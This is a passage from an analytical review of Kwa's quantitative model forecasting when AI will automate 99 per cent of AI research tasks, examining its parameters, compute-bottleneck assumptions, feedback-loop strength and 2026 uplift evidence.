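| Time horizons that grow faster than exponentially | Too late |
| Doing more of one task to make up for less of another | Too late |
| Limits on how far compute can make up for scarce labour | Too early |

Kwa's model treats compute as an exogenous input, so better AI cannot attract the money to buy more of it. *GATE* (2025) includes this economic feedback, with adjustment costs that limit how fast companies can expand.

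The note has no variable for data, and it uses a single variable, C, for the computing power used in experiments, training and running AI researchers. It also assumes that automated tasks never hold anyone up. Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Kwa lets only the share change. If AI did 99 per cent of tasks but only 20 times as fast as people, the gain in labour would be 17-fold instead of 100-fold. With α at about 0.21, the middle of Kwa's range, AI would make research 1.8 times as fast instead of 2.6 times, so this omission matters less than it first appears.

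### The headline by hand

In January 2026, Kwa has software efficiency growing 5-fold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. Start from an automated share of 37.5 per cent, the middle of his range. The odds are then 0.6, and they have to reach 99, a 165-fold increase. With 1/v at 2.85, also the middle of the range, this takes

2.85 × ln 165 / ln 13 = 5.7 years,

which gives a date of late 2031. If 1/v is 1.5, it takes 3.0 years, and if 1/v is 4.2, it takes 8.4 years.

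This calculation uses only the second equation. It includes no feedback from automation to research and no slowdown in compute, yet it comes within about a year of the published median. Running both equations with every parameter at its midpoint gives early 2033. (The note doesn't fully specify compute growth during 2029, so this run uses 2-fold growth.) In this run, by the start of 2035, software is about 44,000 times as efficient and research production has grown about 590-fold. Both figures fall within the ranges that Kwa reports for most of his simulations.

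### What produces the date

Changing one part of the midpoint run at a time shows where the result comes from:

| Change | Date of 99% automation |
|---|---|
| None | Early 2033 |
| AI's help with research stays at its January 2026 level | Late 2033 |
| Software stops improving in January 2026 | About 2050 |
| Compute stops growing in January 2030 | About 2053 |
| Compute stops growing in January 2026 | After 2200 |

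The feedback in which AI speeds up AI research brings the date forward by only about nine months. The date otherwise depends on today's rate of software progress, the modeller's assumed growth in compute, and the curve that converts both into automation. Similarly, the 590-fold growth in research production comes mostly from extra compute, which multiplies production by 112. Further automation multiplies it by 3, and extra people by 1.75.

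Kwa varies v but not the logistic shape. He chose that shape because it is the simplest way to keep a share between 0 and 1, and because it seems natural that each gain in capability should automate a constant fraction of the remaining work. Almost half of the 5.7 years is the rise from 90 to 99 per cent, for which nobody has data. If the effective compute needed for that rise were the square of what the curve implies, that rise would take 2.7 years longer. If 2 per cent of tasks could never be automated, the forecast event would never happen, although AI could still multiply labour 50-fold.

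*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that a 1 per cent gain in technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by a constant percentage. Kwa's curve does the same once f is high, with a percentage equal to v, or about 0.35 at his midpoint. Because the two assumptions are very similar, the paper is not an independent check on the curve.

The 5-fold rate of software progress is another weak point, because the note gives no range for it. Kwa calls the measurement of algorithmic progress one of the two key uncertainties. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from 3-fold to 10-fold a year, although these do not all cover the same parts of AI development. In the hand calculation, 3-fold growth moves the date to early 2033 and 10-fold growth to mid-2030.

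### Why labour's share seems not to matter

Kwa found that the date depends mainly on β and v. The relative importance of labour, α/(α + ζ), made little difference, which he didn't expect readers to guess. He argues that because labour and compute are both growing quickly, it hardly matters which gets more weight.

In the midpoint run, compute grows about 265-fold from January 2026 to January 2033. The labour available for each remaining task grows about 700-fold, partly through hiring and partly because AI takes over the other tasks. Spread over seven years, those are fairly similar growth rates, so moving labour's share from 0.12 to 0.35 brings 99 per cent automation forward by only two or three months.

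That finding depends on compute continuing to grow, which the model takes as an input. If compute stops growing in January 2026, labour becomes the only input that can still grow. AI then reaches 75 per cent automation in 2034 if labour's share is 0.35, but not until 2039 if it is 0.12. Labour's share could therefore matter a great deal if chips, power or money ran short, and Kwa's sensitivity chart does not show that it is unimportant for AI research in general.

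### Stopping compute

Stopping all compute growth in January 2026 is an extreme way to test the effect of adding supply limits back into the model. The automated share still rises to about 75 per cent by 2036, but each further gain takes longer, and reaching 99 per cent takes more than two centuries.

A halt at the start of 2030 is easier to imagine. By then the automated share in the midpoint run is 94 per cent. It then rises slowly, to about 98 per cent by 2036 and 99 per cent around 2053. The 20-year delay makes the halt sound more important than it is, because most of the automation has already happened. The forecast date for 95 per cent automation would barely change.

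These runs may still overestimate the gains from software. Kwa multiplies S by C, so a better algorithm helps by the same factor at any scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme version they describe, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them, so if compute stops growing, capabilities eventually stop improving too. But they point out that researchers may have developed algorithms for large training runs *because* compute was growing. If compute were fixed, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of it.

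### Do labour and compute substitute for each other?

Kwa's Cobb-Douglas form assumes that the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is exactly one. If it were above one, plenty of labour could make up for scarce compute, whereas below one, scarce compute would eventually limit research however much labour there was. Kwa notes that the AI Futures Model uses a value slightly below one, and that his choice leads to earlier dates.

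Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so they examined how much four AI companies had increased their compute per employee in response. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

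They then tried a second specification, in which research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. As the models grow, each such experiment needs more compute. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

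The data cannot show which specification is right. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used one-third as much compute for research as for training, because they had only one report of the ratio, for OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that their second specification therefore treats the number of large experiments as constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The two figures are far apart, though they may be based on different definitions of research.

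Putting these results into Kwa's model shows that the elasticity has little effect if the relevant input is total compute. Reducing the elasticity to zero delays 99 per cent automation by about two months, and raising it to 2.58 hardly changes the date, because labour and compute grow at similar rates. Kwa defends his choice with much the same argument.

But his argument does not cover the second specification. Suppose research depends only on the number of near-frontier experiments, and that experiments and training keep their present shares of compute. Extra compute then goes into larger experiments rather than more of them, so research production stays constant. Under these assumptions, the date moves from early 2033 to late 2040.

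That extreme case also implies that annual software progress should fall from 5-fold to about 2.2-fold within a year. Nothing published in 2026 suggests such a fall, and METR's November study of Anthropic suggests that progress sped up. A milder version remains possible, in which researchers need somewhat larger experiments each year but can still learn a good deal from small ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise concludes that the evidence on compute bottlenecks is mixed and that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow with frontier training runs.

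### How strong is the feedback?

The elasticity matters much more for whether software could keep accelerating with no extra compute or people. Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for this once AI can fully replace human researchers. In Kwa's symbols, software growth explodes if α + ζ is greater than β when labour and compute are good substitutes. In the Cobb-Douglas case, α alone must exceed β. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, β must be negative, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. At Kwa's midpoints, α + ζ is 0.9, α is 0.21 and β is 0.65, so growth explodes only if labour and compute are good substitutes.

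Kwa's own model sets a higher bar, because better software only gradually increases the share of tasks that AI can do. With compute and staff fixed, progress accelerates only if the strength of the loop,

αvf/β,

is greater than one. At the midpoints it is 0.04 in January 2026 and rises to 0.11 at full automation. Even the most favourable values in his ranges give only 0.78. No simulation can therefore produce a self-sustaining acceleration. Kwa says openly that he ruled out such growth to be conservative, so the model is no evidence about whether it will happen.

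Cunningham and colleagues estimate the same loop from other data. They measure AI's capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They multiply three quantities: how much software improves in response to research effort (about 1), how much research effort rises with each point on the index (unknown), and how many points the index rises with software efficiency (about 6.5). For the product to exceed one, each extra point has to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

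To see how close AI is to that threshold, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a 4-fold uplift. Claude had gained 16 points since February 2025, when there was little clear evidence of any uplift. Since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, each point raised the uplift by about 9 per cent. This puts the strength of the loop at about 0.56, or 13 times Kwa's midpoint.

Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much AI helps researchers today and how much that help speeds up research, both of which companies could measure. Cunningham and colleagues use a 4-fold uplift, which they think is very likely an overestimate, while Kwa's starting share implies an uplift of only 1.6. They also treat the whole uplift as a gain in research productivity, whereas labour makes up 23.5 per cent of research inputs at Kwa's midpoint. Using Kwa's figures for both reduces their estimate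 to about 0.045, almost the same as his.

Both calculations put the loop's strength below one, but it may rise above that. Cunningham and colleagues think each point on the index is becoming more valuable. In Kwa's model the loop strengthens in proportion to the automated share of tasks, so if its strength were 0.56 with 37.5 per cent of tasks automated, it would pass one when that share reached 67 per cent.

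### Before 2036?

Kwa concludes from his experiments with this model and variants of the AI Futures Model that "any reasonable timelines model" will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. This is a much stronger claim than the median forecast of 2032.

Kwa's own sensitivity analysis doesn't fully support it. The median date moves into 2036 when 1/v exceeds 3.6, which is within his range of 1.5 to 4.2. If the distribution peaks in the middle of that range, about 10 per cent of simulations have a value that high. A colleague named in the note prefers a range of 2.1 to 4.2, which would raise the figure to about 16 per cent. Slower software progress would also delay the date, but the analysis doesn't test that.

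The models he has in mind also all assume that increases in effective compute smoothly increase automation, so their agreement is weak evidence for the date. Someone who thinks AI research needs data that are slow to collect, or that large experiments are the bottleneck, could reasonably build a model with a median after 2036.

The model's output also differs from the claim. The equations compute the share of tasks that AI can do, and Kwa treats a very high share as roughly equivalent to a superhuman AI researcher. But the last 1 per cent might include choosing what to work on, the skill that the model leaves out. With α at its midpoint value, even 99 per cent automation makes research only 2.6 times as fast as it would be without AI.

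The exceptions are also broad. Kwa uses "a wall" to mean something like slower growth in compute and staff around 2030, no new breakthroughs in how AI systems are built, and no useful new way to spend resources. He argues that companies have already found several ways to keep improving AI, including larger training runs and using more computing power when the AI answers a question, and that one or two more would be enough to avoid a wall. That argument is reasonable, but it comes from outside the model. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 also show that deliberate slowdowns can happen.

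The note does support the narrower claim that AI will probably reach 99 per cent automation before 2036 if compute keeps growing roughly as Kwa assumes and automation follows his curve at a speed within his range. This claim doesn't require time horizons to grow faster than exponentially, which is useful because critics of the AI 2027 forecast concentrated on that assumption.

### Testing the model with old and new data

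Kwa thinks a backtest is probably not feasible because automation is so recent, but the first equation can still be partly tested. When f is close to zero, software growth settles at a rate that depends on α, ζ, β and how fast labour and compute grow. If staff grew 2.5-fold a year and compute 3.3-fold, based on estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, the midpoint parameters imply that software improved 4.8-fold a year, which is within the published range of 3-fold to 10-fold. If β is 0.3, the figure is 30-fold, which nobody has observed.

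Kwa draws every parameter independently, so the past in some of his simulations doesn't match what actually happened. He could discard those simulations or give them less weight. This would probably move the median date later, because they tend to have a low β, which makes software improve faster.

Data from 2026 point the other way. In July, Kwa (2026) estimated how much AI had raised researchers' output, using Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, their output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. He lowered this to roughly 2.5 to allow for AI helping less with important code. The true figure could be below 2 if AI writes much longer code for the same job, or if people now write a lot of code they barely need.

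The same data give a rough test of v. In Kwa's February model, uplift is 1/(1 − f), so uplift minus one equals the odds, f/(1 − f). Merged code rose from 2.5 times the baseline at the end of 2025 to 8 times in the second quarter of 2026. Under the square-root rule, uplift minus one therefore roughly tripled in six months, from 0.58 to 1.83. In the model, it grows 1.6-fold in that time at the midpoint and 2.4-fold with the fastest automation in Kwa's range. The comparison is crude because the July figure measures how much faster each researcher works, while the February figure measures how many extra researchers AI is worth. But it suggests that automation may be moving faster than the fastest rate in Kwa's range.

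METR's November study points in the same direction. Kwa's midpoint parameters imply that AI would have sped up research about 1.2-fold by then. Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from the study, which the model reaches only with its parameters at the most favourable ends of Kwa's ranges. One possibility is that AI already does a larger share of research tasks than Kwa assumed. With α at its midpoint, that share would have to be about 92 per cent to match 1.7, and the curve would then reach 99 per cent in 2029. The other possibility is that extra labour speeds up research more than he assumed. If the estimate from METR's study is right, either would make his dates too late.

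Better measurements of uplift would help most. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts the figure from Anthropic's survey and notes that credible measurements could change the timelines of people on both sides of the argument. There are at least two ways to get them without relying on people's impressions:

- METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) has an AI judge estimate how long the work in each transcript would have taken a person. Its estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of human ones, but the check covered only 34 samples.
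- Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A small but growing fraction of contributors' days produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI.

A single measurement of uplift only helps to fix the starting share. Estimating v requires repeating the measurement as AI improves. Starting from 37.5 per cent automation, the hand calculation predicts an uplift in January 2027 of 2.1 if 1/v is 4.2, 2.5 if it is 2.85, and 4.3 if it is 1.5. A survey could easily distinguish 4.3 from the other two figures, but it would need to be quite precise to distinguish 2.1 from 2.5.

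### Verdicts by use

| Use | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Showing how growth in compute can lead to automation | Adequate | A reader can reproduce the main result by hand |
| Checking whether dates in the early 2030s require faster-than-exponential time horizons | Adequate | The model reaches 2032 without them |
| Deciding what to measure next | Adequate after one change | It identifies β and v, but should also vary the 5-fold rate of software progress |
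| Forecasting the year of 99% automation | Rough guide only | Plausible values of v alone move the date by more than five years, and the 2026 data suggest faster automation |
| Estimating the effect of a limit on compute | Direction only | Better algorithms may depend on scale, and the need for large experiments could add years |
| Judging how much labour matters in AI research | Inadequate if compute stops growing | The reported insensitivity depends on growth in compute from outside the model |
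| Judging whether software progress could sustain its own acceleration | Inadequate | The parameter ranges rule it out in advance |
| Giving the probability of superhuman AI researchers by 2036 | Inadequate | The model leaves out research taste, data and deliberate slowdowns |
| Predicting the effects of a pause or a new law | Inadequate | Nothing in the equations responds to public or government concern |
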